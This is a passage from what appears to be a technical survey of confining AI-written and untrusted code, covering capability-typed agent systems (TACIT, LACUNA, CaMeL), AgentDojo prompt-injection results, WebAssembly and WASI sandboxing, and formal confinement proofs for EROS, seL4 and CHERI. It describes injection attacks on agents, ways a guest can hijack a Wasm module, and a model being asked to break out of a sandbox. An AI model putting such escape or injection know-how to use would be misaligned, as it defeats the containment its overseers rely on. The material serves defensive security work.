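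The wrapper did not prevent the agents from doing legitimate work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain ones, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. These differences don't show that wrapping secrets makes agents more capable. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score with plain secrets may be an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

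The guarantee does not cover some dangers. Scala's rules do not apply to external programs that the agent starts, so protection there depends on which commands the user has allowed. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. They also exclude wrong answers and leaks through timing from the guarantee. A secret in a folder that nobody marked as classified reaches the agent as plain text.

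TACIT's trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, the capability library and any local model. The reusable part of TACIT, which includes that library, is about 1,000 lines long, so a person can review it, but the compiler is far larger.

### Can agents still do their work?

Agents did about as well with TACIT as without it on two benchmarks, even though Scala with capture checking is rare in the data that models learn from. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calling on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, running three models ten times on each airline and retail task. TACIT did slightly better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

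The compiler rejected few snippets on τ²-bench. Between 0.32% and 7.93% needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Odersky and colleagues credit the small gains to structured data and clear error messages, which seems plausible. But the airline and retail tools return their data unwrapped, so τ²-bench measures how well agents write typed Scala, not how well they work with data they can't see.

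### LACUNA and CaMeL

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use the same type checker and build the agent into the program. The programmer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`. When the program reaches that point, a model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks the code as if the programmer had typed it there. The code can use the variables, functions and tools in scope at that point, so the scope determines the agent's permissions. To let an agent read a file but not send it anywhere, a programmer can put a file capability in scope and leave out any network capability. As in TACIT, the compiler rejects any result that would carry a capability out of its block.

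LACUNA accepts or rejects each snippet as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. An agent that checked each line only when running it would have changed the balance before finding the error.

On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which we find hard to accept, since the gap is about 55 tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and ordinary tool calling solved 33.2%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's snippets in the retail domain and 89% of Gemini's in telecom, where most turns made no progress. These rates are far higher than TACIT's. The two studies used different models and settings, so we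 can't tell how much of the difference is due to LACUNA's design, but TACIT's low retry rates don't carry over to every model and task.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks data rather than code. It labels data as a program runs, and a special interpreter follows the labels from step to step. One model plans the work and another extracts information from untrusted text. Odersky and colleagues list several drawbacks. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python in which the agent cannot define its own functions, and the labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. CaMeL competes with their own system, so their account may be less generous than it could be. They also regard run-time policies and static checks as complementary, and suggest adding checks such as audit logs to TACIT's library.

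AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the results of an agent's tools, gives a rough comparison of the three systems. The table shows the percentage of legitimate tasks each completed. The figures for CaMeL come from its own developers.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
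| | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's usefulness as comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for some cells of the table. But with o4-mini-high, CaMeL's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points higher on the workspace tasks and 21 points higher on the Slack tasks. Many of the tools in the AgentDojo port return wrapped data, unlike those in τ²-bench. The wrapper may therefore have lowered TACIT's completion rate, although the systems differ in too many ways for us to be confident.

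All three systems stopped nearly every attack. In roughly 1,900 injection trials each, one attack succeeded against CaMeL, one against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. In the attack that succeeded against TACIT, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker planted praise for a rival hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the rival as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues reasonably say that this isn't a hole in the type system, since the policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user.

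LACUNA's eight failures are more instructive. Zhao and colleagues gave each agent only the capabilities its task required, but they note that an attacker can still steer a model into misusing a capability the task legitimately needs. The compiler enforces the scope the programmer chose, but it can't check whether that scope was wise. LACUNA also depends on safe mode, and Zhao and colleagues advise treating the model's code as ordinary untrusted code without it.

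### Is capture checking itself sound?

A type checker is sound if every program it accepts behaves as its types specify. Researchers usually prove soundness for a calculus, a very small language with little beyond the features being studied. *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) reports that an early calculus for capture checking already had a machine-checked proof. It also provides one for that calculus's successor, which previously had a proof only on paper.

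That successor was too limited for ordinary collections such as lists of files. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that attempts to extend it in the Scala compiler ran into several soundness problems. They designed a new calculus and proved in Lean, a proof checker, that its programs keep to their types and cannot use a scoped capability outside its scope. They also rebuilt the compiler's capture checker on the new design. The notation programmers use is richer than the calculus. Xu and colleagues proved on paper that a model of that notation can be translated into the calculus, but Lean has not checked that proof.

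In *System Capybara*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) prove something closer to what TACIT needs. Their theorem, also checked in Lean, shows that a well-typed program in their core calculus reads, writes or uses up memory only as its capture sets allow. The system also distinguishes reading from writing and rules out data races, in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same data at the same time.

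We think these proofs are strong evidence that the idea behind capture checking is right. The proofs do not cover the Scala compiler, which could implement the idea wrongly, or the standard library, which safe mode largely assumes to be safe. When Xu and colleagues converted about 30,000 lines of the library in 2025, they left in five unsafe casts and removed capture sets by hand in 25 places. They say one of these workarounds is unsound, because a value can gain capabilities that an older reference to it doesn't list.

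A mistake in the library's types can also go unnoticed for a while. `Try`, the type that TACIT uses to contain exceptions, used to count as pure. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was wrong because a `Try` value can raise its stored exception again later, which requires a capability. The paper corrects the type and proves in Lean that the extended calculus is safe. The missing capability controls exceptions, not files or the network, so the error doesn't imply that TACIT leaked anything.

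Odersky and colleagues write that a further argument is still needed to prove that safe mode itself provides its intended guarantees. They point to the RustBelt project, which did comparable work for the programming language Rust. Rust also lets trusted library code use unsafe features behind a safe interface.

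## How does WebAssembly isolate a program from its host?

Joe-E works only for Java and capture checking only for Scala, so neither helps if the AI system writes the sales program in C. Code in many languages, including C, can be compiled to WebAssembly, or Wasm, a portable instruction format whose programs can use only their own memory and the functions the host supplies. Browser makers created it for web pages, but W3C's *Introduction* (2026) to version 3.0 of the standard explains that the design doesn't depend on a browser. Servers and desktop computers now run it too.

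A compiler turns the program's source code into a Wasm module, a file that contains functions and a list of everything they need from outside. A runtime then loads the module and usually translates it into machine code. Wasmtime, which the non-profit Bytecode Alliance develops, is one of the most widely used runtimes outside browsers. The manager has to trust the runtime but not the compiler, because the runtime checks the module.

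### Checks before the program runs

The first check is validation, which happens before any of the guest's code runs. Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. The validator follows the types of those values through each function:

```
i32.const 200     # stack: integer
i32.const 50      # stack: integer, integer
i32.sub           # stack: integer
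```

If the second line supplied a fractional number, the subtraction would have the wrong type of input, and the runtime would reject the whole module. The validator also checks that every direct call names a function that exists and that every jump lands at a permitted point in the same function. Jumps can only go to the edges of properly nested blocks, so the validator can check the code in a single quick pass.

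Validation doesn't try to predict what the program will do, so a sales program that counts refunds as revenue passes without difficulty.

### Keeping the guest in its own memory

A guest keeps most of its data in linear memory, a single row of numbered bytes. Its addresses are positions in that row, and the runtime adds them to a starting point that the guest never sees. Each instruction that reads or writes memory combines an address, which the program calculates as it runs, with a fixed offset. The runtime allows the access only if

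address + offset + size ≤ length of the memory

Imagine a memory of 100 bytes, numbered 0 to 99, and a guest that wants to read four bytes:

| Address | Offset | Bytes requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 96 to 99 | Allowed |
| 90 | 8 | 98 to 101 | Trap |
| 4,294,967,290 | 10 | 4,294,967,300 to 4,294,967,303 | Trap |

A trap stops the guest immediately and is reported to the host. The guest cannot catch it and continue. The last row shows why the runtime must compute the sum exactly. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295, so the sum would come out as 4 and the runtime would allow the read.

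WebAssembly memory comes in pages of 65,536 bytes, according to WAT Docs' *Execution Model*. Checking every access in software would slow the program down, so Wasmtime normally leaves the checking to the processor, as its *Security* page explains. A 32-bit address can reach at most 4 GiB, so Wasmtime reserves that whole range of addresses, plus a guard region after it, and makes only the guest's current pages usable. The reservation uses almost no physical memory. If the guest accesses an address outside its pages, the processor raises a fault, which Wasmtime turns into a trap.

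Wasmtime also puts a 2 GB guard region in front of the memory. No correct Wasm program could reach it, but it guards against Wasmtime's compiler mistaking a large positive offset for a negative one. Bugs of that general type have caused real sandbox escapes. Wasm 3.0 added 64-bit addresses, which can in theory cover 16 exabytes (Rossberg, 2025). No runtime can reserve a range that large, so 64-bit memories need explicit bounds checks.

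### Keeping the guest to its own code

When one function calls another, the computer must remember where to resume afterwards. Native programs keep this return address in ordinary memory, close to their data. A bug that writes past the end of a list can overwrite the address, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Wasmtime stores return addresses where the guest's instructions cannot reach them.

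Programs also choose functions as they run, for instance to format dates differently from prices. A C program normally does this by jumping to an address held in memory. A Wasm guest instead supplies a number, which the runtime looks up in a table of functions. Suppose entry 0 takes one integer and returns one, and entry 1 takes two integers and returns nothing. If the calling code expects a function of the first type, 0 works, 1 traps because the types differ, and 7 traps because the table has no such entry.

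On its own, the guest can only calculate. To do anything else, such as open a file or find out the time, it has to call a function that the host has supplied. W3C's standard describes this restriction as "no ambient access" to the computer. The module lists the functions it needs as imports, each with a name and a type, and it cannot start until the host has provided every one.

In object-capability terms, the host creates the guest and gives it its first references. The protection is coarser than in Joe-E, though, because any function in a module can call any of the module's imports. If the sales program includes a third-party charting library, the library can use both of the manager's grants.

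### Memory bugs inside the guest

Wasm protects the host from the guest, but it does much less to protect the guest from its own bugs. The runtime checks that each access falls within the guest's memory, but not that it stays within the intended object. Suppose the sales program, written in C, sets aside 20 bytes for a customer's name and stores the month's total just after it. A longer name could overwrite the total and make the report wrong, though the payroll would still be safe.

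Some local variables avoid this danger because the runtime keeps them with the return addresses. WebAssembly's *Security* explains that compilers must put others, such as those the program refers to by address, on a second stack in linear memory, where an overflow can overwrite them. It also says that an attacker can hijack a module through its indirect calls. If a memory bug changes the number 0 to the number of another function with the same type, the call still passes the runtime's check. The attacker can't add new code but can make existing functions run in an order the programmer never intended.

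In the manager's case, an attacker might use a malicious sales record to take over the sales program in this way. The attacker would then have only the program's two grants, but these are enough to falsify the report. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these bugs. Rossberg also notes that a Wasm 3.0 module can keep private data in a separate memory.

### Files as handles

Wasm itself defines no functions for files, clocks or networks. WASI, the standard interface for these, has had three main releases, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. WASI's *Security* describes the policy as "deny-by-default".

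The host opens certain directories before the guest starts and passes it a handle for each. In the 0.2 interface, which Debian's *preopens.wit* reproduces, the guest calls a function that returns a list of these handles with their paths. Every path the guest uses after that is relative to one of the handles. The guest can request `march.csv` in the sales folder, but it has no way to request a file elsewhere on the disk. The runtime must also refuse paths that lead outside the folder, including through links.

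A guest's handle is a small number, which the runtime looks up in a table that belongs to that guest alone. The guest can easily make up a number, but only those the host has already assigned will work.

In WASI 0.1, a module's imports show what kinds of operation it can request, but the host chooses at startup which directories the module can access. From 0.2, files, networking, clocks and randomness are separate imports, so anyone can see from the program file whether the program could use the network.

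WASI 0.3, released in June 2026, changed how programs use the network. In 0.2 a guest had to pass a network handle into each operation. The host now grants access once for the whole program, according to the WASI release notes. The boundary with the host is as strong as before, but the change is a small step back towards ambient authority, because code inside the guest no longer needs a reference to the network to use it.

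### The sales program's imports

WASI 0.3 defines a standard set of imports for command-line programs. Built for that set, the sales program would have these imports and no others:

| Import | What the manager's host supplies |
|---|---|
| Files | The sales folder, read-only, and an empty output folder, read-write |
| Environment settings | None |
| Standard input | Nothing to read |
| Standard output and errors | Text that the manager can see |
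| Exit | The ability to stop |
| Clocks | The current time, to date the report |
| Random numbers | Random numbers |
| Sockets (network connections) | A version that refuses every connection |

The program cannot reach the payroll or the secret key because none of its imports give access to them. Its environment settings are empty, so it cannot read any keys stored in the host's environment.

The second grant is wider than the single output file the manager had in mind. Wasmtime's *filesystem.rs*, the code that handles these grants, starts with no directories and marks each one the host adds as read-only or read-write, with no write-only setting. A program with read-write access can create, change and delete anything in the folder, so the manager should provide an empty one. A stricter option would be to have the program print the report as text and the host save it, which removes the need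 for an output folder.

Permission to print can also give a program far more authority than the manager expects, because many terminals treat certain sequences of characters as commands. Depending on the terminal, these commands can write files or insert text as if the user had typed it. Wasmtime therefore replaces such sequences with inert text when the output goes to a terminal.

The sales program never uses the network, so its import list would ideally leave out sockets. If the host refused to supply them, the program would not start. Bytecode Alliance's *The road to Component Model 1.0* describes a plan for optional imports, partly so that standard libraries no longer force programs to import files and sockets they may not need. Until optional imports arrive, a long import list may reflect the standard library more than the program's own needs.

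### Splitting a program into components

The component model, a layer on top of Wasm, can divide authority within a program. When ordinary modules share memory, a bug in one can corrupt another's data. A component cannot export its memory, and it interacts with the rest of the program only through typed functions, whose arguments can be text, lists and records as well as numbers.

The chart library could run as its own component. It would receive a list of monthly totals and return a picture, like the image plug-in for Joe-E, and it would have no imports for file access.

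Hickey (2024) describes components as suited to "mutually distrusting" code that shares nothing. Components can pass each other references to resources with little overhead, but the runtime has to copy data such as a list of bytes. This copying discourages programmers from splitting a program into components that are too small.

Bytecode Alliance's *Why the Component Model?* points out that people can analyse the graph of connections between components, for example to verify that a component with business logic has no access to one that holds personal data. This is Miller's graph of references with components as the nodes. It is much smaller than a graph of every object in the program, so a person can often read it directly. The model is in production use, although the Bytecode Alliance had not finished version 1.0 when it set out its plans in 2026.

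### Limits on memory and time

None of the checks so far would stop the sales program from running for ever. The host has to set limits on memory and time separately.

Memory is the simpler of the two to limit, because a guest must request more pages from the runtime. The host can supply a function that approves or refuses each request. If the limit is 64 MiB, or 1,024 pages, a guest with 1,000 pages that requests 100 more gets an error code and keeps the pages it has. According to Wasmtime's *ResourceLimiter*, the limit excludes some of the memory the runtime uses for its own record-keeping and any memory that the host's functions use on the guest's behalf.

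Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to limit how long a guest runs. The host can give the guest "fuel", which runs down as the guest executes instructions. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime either stops the guest for good or pauses it so the host can resume or end it. The same program with the same inputs and fuel will normally stop at the same instruction every time, which makes failures easy to reproduce. The other method uses clock-based "epochs". It slows programs by around 10%, less than fuel does, but the stopping point varies from run to run. With either method, the program may stop halfway through writing the report.

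Other sandboxes may have weaker time limits. HubSpot warns that timeouts in its Wasm sandbox for Python take effect only when the guest calls a host function, so a long calculation can run past its deadline. Compiling a module to machine code also takes time. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts it as a vulnerability if a guest can loop forever despite its fuel limit, but not if the compiler loops forever. A host that accepts code from strangers should therefore limit compilation time too.

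Fuel also doesn't measure the work a guest makes the host do. A single call to write a file uses little fuel but can keep the disk busy for much longer than the fuel used would suggest. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, found that malicious guests could use WASI's functions to exhaust the host's resources and severely slow the whole system. The manager would be wise to put ordinary operating-system limits, such as a disk quota, on the runtime as well.

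### Isolates, containers and virtual machines

Wasm competes with three other common ways to run untrusted code. A JavaScript isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine's memory and state, and one process can hold many of them. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor controls it. Small virtual machines start quickly enough to use for a single task. microsandbox, a product for running AI agents, gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system.

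| Sandbox | Trusted computing base | Guest's default powers |
|---|---|---|
| Wasm runtime | The runtime's compiler or interpreter, its supporting code, its WASI functions and the host's operating system | Calculate in its own memory |
| JavaScript isolate | The JavaScript engine, any functions the host adds and the host's operating system | Calculate and use the language's built-in objects, including a clock |
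| Container | The kernel it shares with the host and the software that sets up the container | Run ordinary programs, make most requests to the kernel and usually contact the network |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, its simulated devices and usually the host's kernel | Run a complete operating system, with network access if the host connects it |

All four depend on the processor too. The table's list of Wasm runtime parts comes from *Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which also notes that V8, the engine in Chrome, runs both JavaScript and Wasm. A Wasm guest in a browser therefore relies on much of the same code as a JavaScript isolate. Outside browsers, a standalone runtime can leave out the code for running JavaScript, and researchers have formally verified parts of some runtimes.

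A Wasm guest has the narrowest default powers, which suits a job like the sales report. It depends on the host's kernel but cannot make requests to it directly, while a program in a container does so constantly. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (Wiegratz, 2023) simulated attacks on both and concluded that Wasm exposes less to an attacker but is no "silver bullet". Containers have better-established limits on shared resources, because Linux can cap the processor time, memory and disk traffic of a whole group of programs.

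Containers and virtual machines are more convenient when the guest needs existing software, such as a database or a full set of programming tools, because much of it does not run under Wasm. A host can also run a Wasm runtime inside a small virtual machine, so that an attacker would have to break out of both.

### Two designs for AI-written code

AI systems often write Python, which is hard to compile directly to Wasm because a Python program can create new code as it runs. The program needs an interpreter, so the usual solution is to compile the interpreter to Wasm. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) does this with MicroPython, a small version of Python for simple devices, and the resulting module is only 362 KB. Willison, who develops the data tool Datasette, uses it to run code that an AI agent writes while answering questions about a database.

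The Python interpreter runs as the guest in Wasmtime and reads the agent's code as text. The host can offer functions, such as one that queries a single table, and the agent's code can call nothing else outside the sandbox. To keep variables between pieces of code, the interpreter calls a host function that waits until more code is ready. Wasmtime limits the guest's memory and gives it 20 million units of fuel by default. Willison is not confident in that figure because the units are hard to relate to real work.

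A coding agent wrote much of this sandbox, including 78 lines of C that connect Python to the host's functions. Willison, who is not a C programmer, read those lines, had two models explain them and tested them heavily. He argues that a flaw in the C could at worst make the guest fail with an exception. That is nearly right for the host, since the C runs inside the guest, but a flaw could also produce wrong answers. The Python library on the host's side deserves more scrutiny because it sets the limits and supplies the functions, which makes it part of the trusted computing base.

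Willison also asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote. One model's failure is weak evidence that the sandbox would stop a capable adversary. He released the package as an alpha and does not yet recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

The other design, a prototype coding agent, removes the shell, which most coding agents use to run arbitrary commands. The agent can execute code only by writing Rust, compiling it to Wasm and running the result in Wasmtime, with a default limit of 20 billion units of fuel. Each request to run a module must name the directories the module may use, and the agent's log records the request. A supervisor can therefore see which directories a run could have changed, and reject a request for the wrong one, without understanding the Rust.

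That log is valuable, but the model still chooses which directories to request. It could request the payroll folder, and the runtime would grant access unless something else blocked the request. The agent also has tools that read and write files directly, outside Wasm, and these need separate limits. Finally, the design can't easily use libraries that run their own code during compilation, because that code would run outside the sandbox.

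Most coding agents depend on the shell, so removing it is a drastic restriction. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a less drastic approach that works with existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The agent itself runs outside the sandbox, but every command it issues runs in a sandboxed Linux system that can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows. Willison released three interchangeable prototypes, one based on Wasm, one on Apple's containers and one on QEMU, a program that simulates a complete computer.

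## What has been proved about confinement, and on what assumptions?

The trusted parts of whichever sandbox the manager chooses have to work against every possible guest. A proof can establish this for all programs at once, which testing can't do because a test runs only particular programs and nobody has read this guest's code. Miller's argument that separate groups of objects stay separate is a small example that relies only on the four ways to gain a reference. Researchers have proved comparable results for operating-system kernels, processors and Wasm compilers. They usually write these proofs in a proof checker such as Isabelle or Rocq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

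Each proof is about a mathematical model of the system, so the result applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves as the model describes.

### EROS and the test for harmless capabilities

EROS is a capability-based operating system developed by Jonathan Shapiro, Miller's co-author on *Paradigm Regained*. A component called a constructor starts new programs. Suppose an outside company supplies the sales program, and the manager wants to be sure it can't send the sales figures back to the company. The constructor examines the capabilities the company built into the program, without looking at the program's instructions. If the capabilities are all harmless, the program starts with no way to communicate outwards, and the manager can then add the two grants.

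A read-only capability may not be harmless. If a program can read a folder that contains a capability for writing to a file, it can take that capability and use it. EROS therefore has "weak" capabilities. According to Heiser (2002), any capability that a program obtains through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the program never gains the power to write, however many steps it takes. Shapiro (2005) adds in a mailing-list reply, *Re: confinement with endogenous verification*, that only objects implemented by the kernel count as harmless in this sense. A capability for sending messages to another process does not count, because that process could do anything with what it receives.

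In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, Shapiro and Weber (2000) proved that a program that passes the test at the start stays confined, whatever it does afterwards. Their model covers a broad class of capability systems, including EROS, and the result holds for every system in that class.

"Confined" here refers to overt communication, which uses the channels the system provides for sending things. A program might still signal data through a covert channel, for example by varying how heavily it uses the processor. Shapiro explains that it can't send a capability that way, because the receiver has no operation that turns data into a capability. In a passage from the same discussion, quoted by Brunswick (2005), Shapiro concedes that a program could use its own capability on an outsider's behalf and pass the results along covertly, but this ends when somebody stops the program.

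### seL4: limits on what a component can change

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues point out in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that nothing formally connected Shapiro and Weber's model to the code of EROS. A programming error in the kernel could have broken confinement without contradicting the theorem. The seL4 researchers set out to supply the missing connection between model and code.

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides a few basic services, such as memory protection and message passing, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. It consists of 8,830 lines of C. Each program has a table of capabilities in memory that only the kernel can change, and refers to a capability by its position in the table. Like a WASI guest with its handles, a program can make up a position but can't make up a capability.

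In 2009 the team finished proving that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. For any starting state and any sequence of events:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification

The proof took about 25 person-years. It meant that later proofs took much less work, because researchers could reason about the far simpler specification and still draw conclusions about the code.

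A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many to reason about one at a time. Sewell and colleagues therefore summarise them in a policy graph. Each node is a label that stands for a whole component and everything belonging to it. Each arrow carries a type of authority, such as Read, Write, Send or Receive. The label "Everything" covers any authority that doesn't fit a narrower type, and the proof treats it as complete control. A policy for the sales report might have these arrows:

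| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sales program | Read | Sales records |
| Sales program | Write | Report |
| Mail system | Read | Report |
| Payroll program | Read, Write | Payroll records |

The theorems apply to a component only if the policy is well formed for it, which requires four things:

- The component has complete control over nothing but itself. If it controlled another component, it could make that component act on its behalf, so separating the two would be pointless.
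- It has every kind of authority over itself.
- If one component can send capabilities to another in messages, the two control each other completely. In practice this means they must share a label.
- If an interrupt (a signal from a device) can send a message to some component, the component that happens to be running may send a message there too. This condition exists because the proof attributes every change to whichever component is running when the interrupt arrives.

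The authority-confinement theorem states that no call to the kernel can take the system outside its policy. If the authority that exists before the call fits the graph, so does the authority that exists afterwards:

authority before ⊆ policy ⟹ authority after ⊆ policy

In the seL4 proof, "authority" includes more than the capabilities in a program's table. For speed, the kernel doesn't recheck a capability when a delayed message goes through. The proof accounts for this gap by counting a program that is waiting to send as having authority, even if somebody has since removed its capability. The revocable membrane had a similar gap between checking and forwarding.

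The integrity theorem shows that a running component can change only the data the policy lets it change, whatever kernel calls it makes. In the example, the sales program can alter itself and the report, but not the payroll records. The limit on each call extends to any sequence of calls, so it holds for as long as the component runs.

### A router that nobody has to read

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which hold material of different secrecy. Information must not pass between the networks. The router that carries the traffic is a complete Linux system with millions of lines of code, far too many to verify. When the user asks to change networks, a small program called the router manager destroys the router, takes away all the access it had, starts a fresh copy and connects that copy to the other network.

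While the terminal is using network B, the policy gives the router authority to read and write B and the terminal's own connection, but no authority over A. The policy is well formed for the router, so the theorems apply. Linux can't alter anything on network A, even if an attacker has taken control of Linux, and establishing this doesn't require reading Linux's code.

The router manager needs access to both networks, so the policy is not well formed for it. The theorems don't apply while it is running, and somebody has to examine its code instead. Once it has reconnected the router, the theorems apply again under a new policy. Miller's tighter bound on authority also combines a general argument with an examination of particular code.

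The example was incomplete when Sewell and colleagues published it. Integrity limits what the router can change but not what it can read, and they had not yet verified the system's initial set-up.

The proof took about ten person-months. It uncovered no behaviour that broke integrity, but it clarified a known weakness in one of seL4's features, a fast way of calling a server. This feature gave the client so much authority over the server that the two had to share a label, so developers could not use it between components that distrust each other. An earlier proof had found a few real violations in the specification, involving access rights that made little sense, and the team removed those rights.

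### Keeping secrets on seL4

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, extended the results to secrecy. Here the components are partitions, each able to hold many programs. If the policy gives information no path from the payroll's partition to the sales program's, then everything the sales program can observe must be the same in any two runs of the machine that differ only in the contents of the payroll. This property is called noninterference. Murray and colleagues proved a version for policies in which information may pass from one partition to another only through a third, such as one holding a program that checks outgoing reports.

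Their threat model suits unread code well. They assume that every program running after start-up is malicious, that all of these programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows everything about the system, including its code and configuration, except what the other partitions contain.

In return, the theorem requires a restrictive configuration:

| Feature | Required arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
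| Processor | One core | The model covers only one |
| Devices | No direct access to memory | A device with such access could bypass the kernel's protection |
| Interrupts | Partitions never receive them and must check their devices regularly | Their arrival would reveal information |
| Scheduling | Partitions take turns in a fixed order, for fixed periods | A partition's activity can't influence which one runs next |
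| Messages between partitions | One-way notifications or shared memory | A sender that waits for a receiver learns when the receiver is ready |
| Capabilities | Partitions can't send them to one another | The policy would no longer limit authority |

The first program to run on the machine sets all this up and then destroys itself. The theorem covers only what happens afterwards, and it assumes that this program worked correctly.

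Within a partition, programs can still use nearly all of seL4's services, and a modified version of Linux can run there. The manager could therefore run an ordinary sales program without rewriting it for seL4. The proof revealed no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but it did identify features that the configuration must forbid between partitions. For example, deleting a capability in one partition could have an effect visible in another.

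The proof does not cover timing channels. A partition can overrun its turn slightly by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, although Sison (2026) describes work to extend seL4's proofs to cover protection against them.

### CHERI: capabilities in the processor

seL4 protects memory in large blocks, because it relies on the memory hardware of ordinary processors. CHERI, a design led by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, extends the processor so that it can enforce much finer limits. A CHERI pointer is a capability that contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers and a list of permitted uses. The hardware attaches a hidden one-bit tag to show that the capability is genuine. Programs can move a capability, shrink its bounds or remove permissions.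 No instruction can widen the bounds or add permissions, and if a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag.

*Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues) describes a C program that stores a harmless number in the four bytes starting at address 20 and a secret key in the next four. A bug moves a pointer from the number to address 24, and the program tries to print the value there. On an ordinary computer, it often prints the key. On CHERI, the pointer's bounds still cover only bytes 20 to 23, so the processor stops the program. The programmer has to recompile the code for CHERI but doesn't have to change it.

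The same mechanism can divide a program into compartments. To let one compartment call another, the system "seals" two capabilities, one for the second compartment's code and one for its data. The caller can't read or change anything through a sealed capability. It can only jump to the fixed entry point, and the processor unseals both capabilities as it makes the jump.

To state what a compartment could ever do, Nienhuis and colleagues define its reachable capabilities. These include:

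- every valid capability in the registers it can use
- every capability it could load from memory through one it can already reach
- every weaker version of a reachable capability
- every capability it could seal or unseal with the sealing capabilities it can reach.

They then prove that arbitrary code can't enlarge this set. If s is the state at the start and s′ is any later state before control passes to another compartment, then

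reachable(s′) ⊆ reachable(s)

provided the code has no access to special system registers. Miller's graph of references gives the same kind of bound, but he assumed that the language would enforce it. Here the theorem concerns the instructions themselves, so it covers programs in any language, including machine code written by an attacker.

A second theorem is about isolation. If the host has set up a compartment so that it can reach only its own memory, running it leaves all other memory and almost all special registers unchanged. When the compartment hands over control, execution continues either in the operating system's exception-handling code or at an entry point the compartment was allowed to call.

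The model defines the complete instruction set in about 7,000 lines and is detailed enough to boot an operating system. Completeness matters because any of the roughly 180 instructions could break the guarantee, including those that have nothing to do with capabilities. The proof took about three of the roughly 120 person-years spent on the whole CHERI project.

Nienhuis and colleagues found faults in CHERI's design, which engineers had already reviewed with care. Some instructions could write one byte past the permitted region, others could read memory without permission, and the instruction for calling another compartment exposed a capability that it should have hidden. They also found that a security property in CHERI's documentation was false as written. It implied that a trusted component would lose access to its own memory as soon as another program called it. The designers had only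 outlined a proof of that property on paper.

Handwritten proofs of confinement can contain errors. Nienhuis and colleagues cite work by Doerrie, who used a proof checker and found flaws in an earlier handwritten proof for an idealised capability machine.

The theorems exclude timing, power consumption and machines with several processor cores. They also don't rule out every leak of ordinary data that a program could observe, because the definition leaves chip designers some freedom, which a malicious designer could use to reveal secrets. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) extends the approach to Morello, a prototype processor from the chip designer Arm, and proves that its components can protect their contents from arbitrary code. These results don't protect a compartment from badly written system software. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026)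 found that leftover capabilities let code escape its compartment on two operating systems for CHERI.

### A contract for unknown code

The CHERI theorems describe what untrusted code can do until it hands over control. In practice, a host and its guest call each other many times, and the host's data must stay consistent throughout. Cerise, a system for proving facts about programs on a simplified capability machine, handles this with a "universal contract", a specification that every possible program satisfies.

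The contract depends on which values are "safe to share" with an adversary. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, explain the definition, which in outline is:

| Value | Safe to share if |
|---|---|
| Number | Always |
| Capability to read and write memory | The memory holds only safe values and always will |
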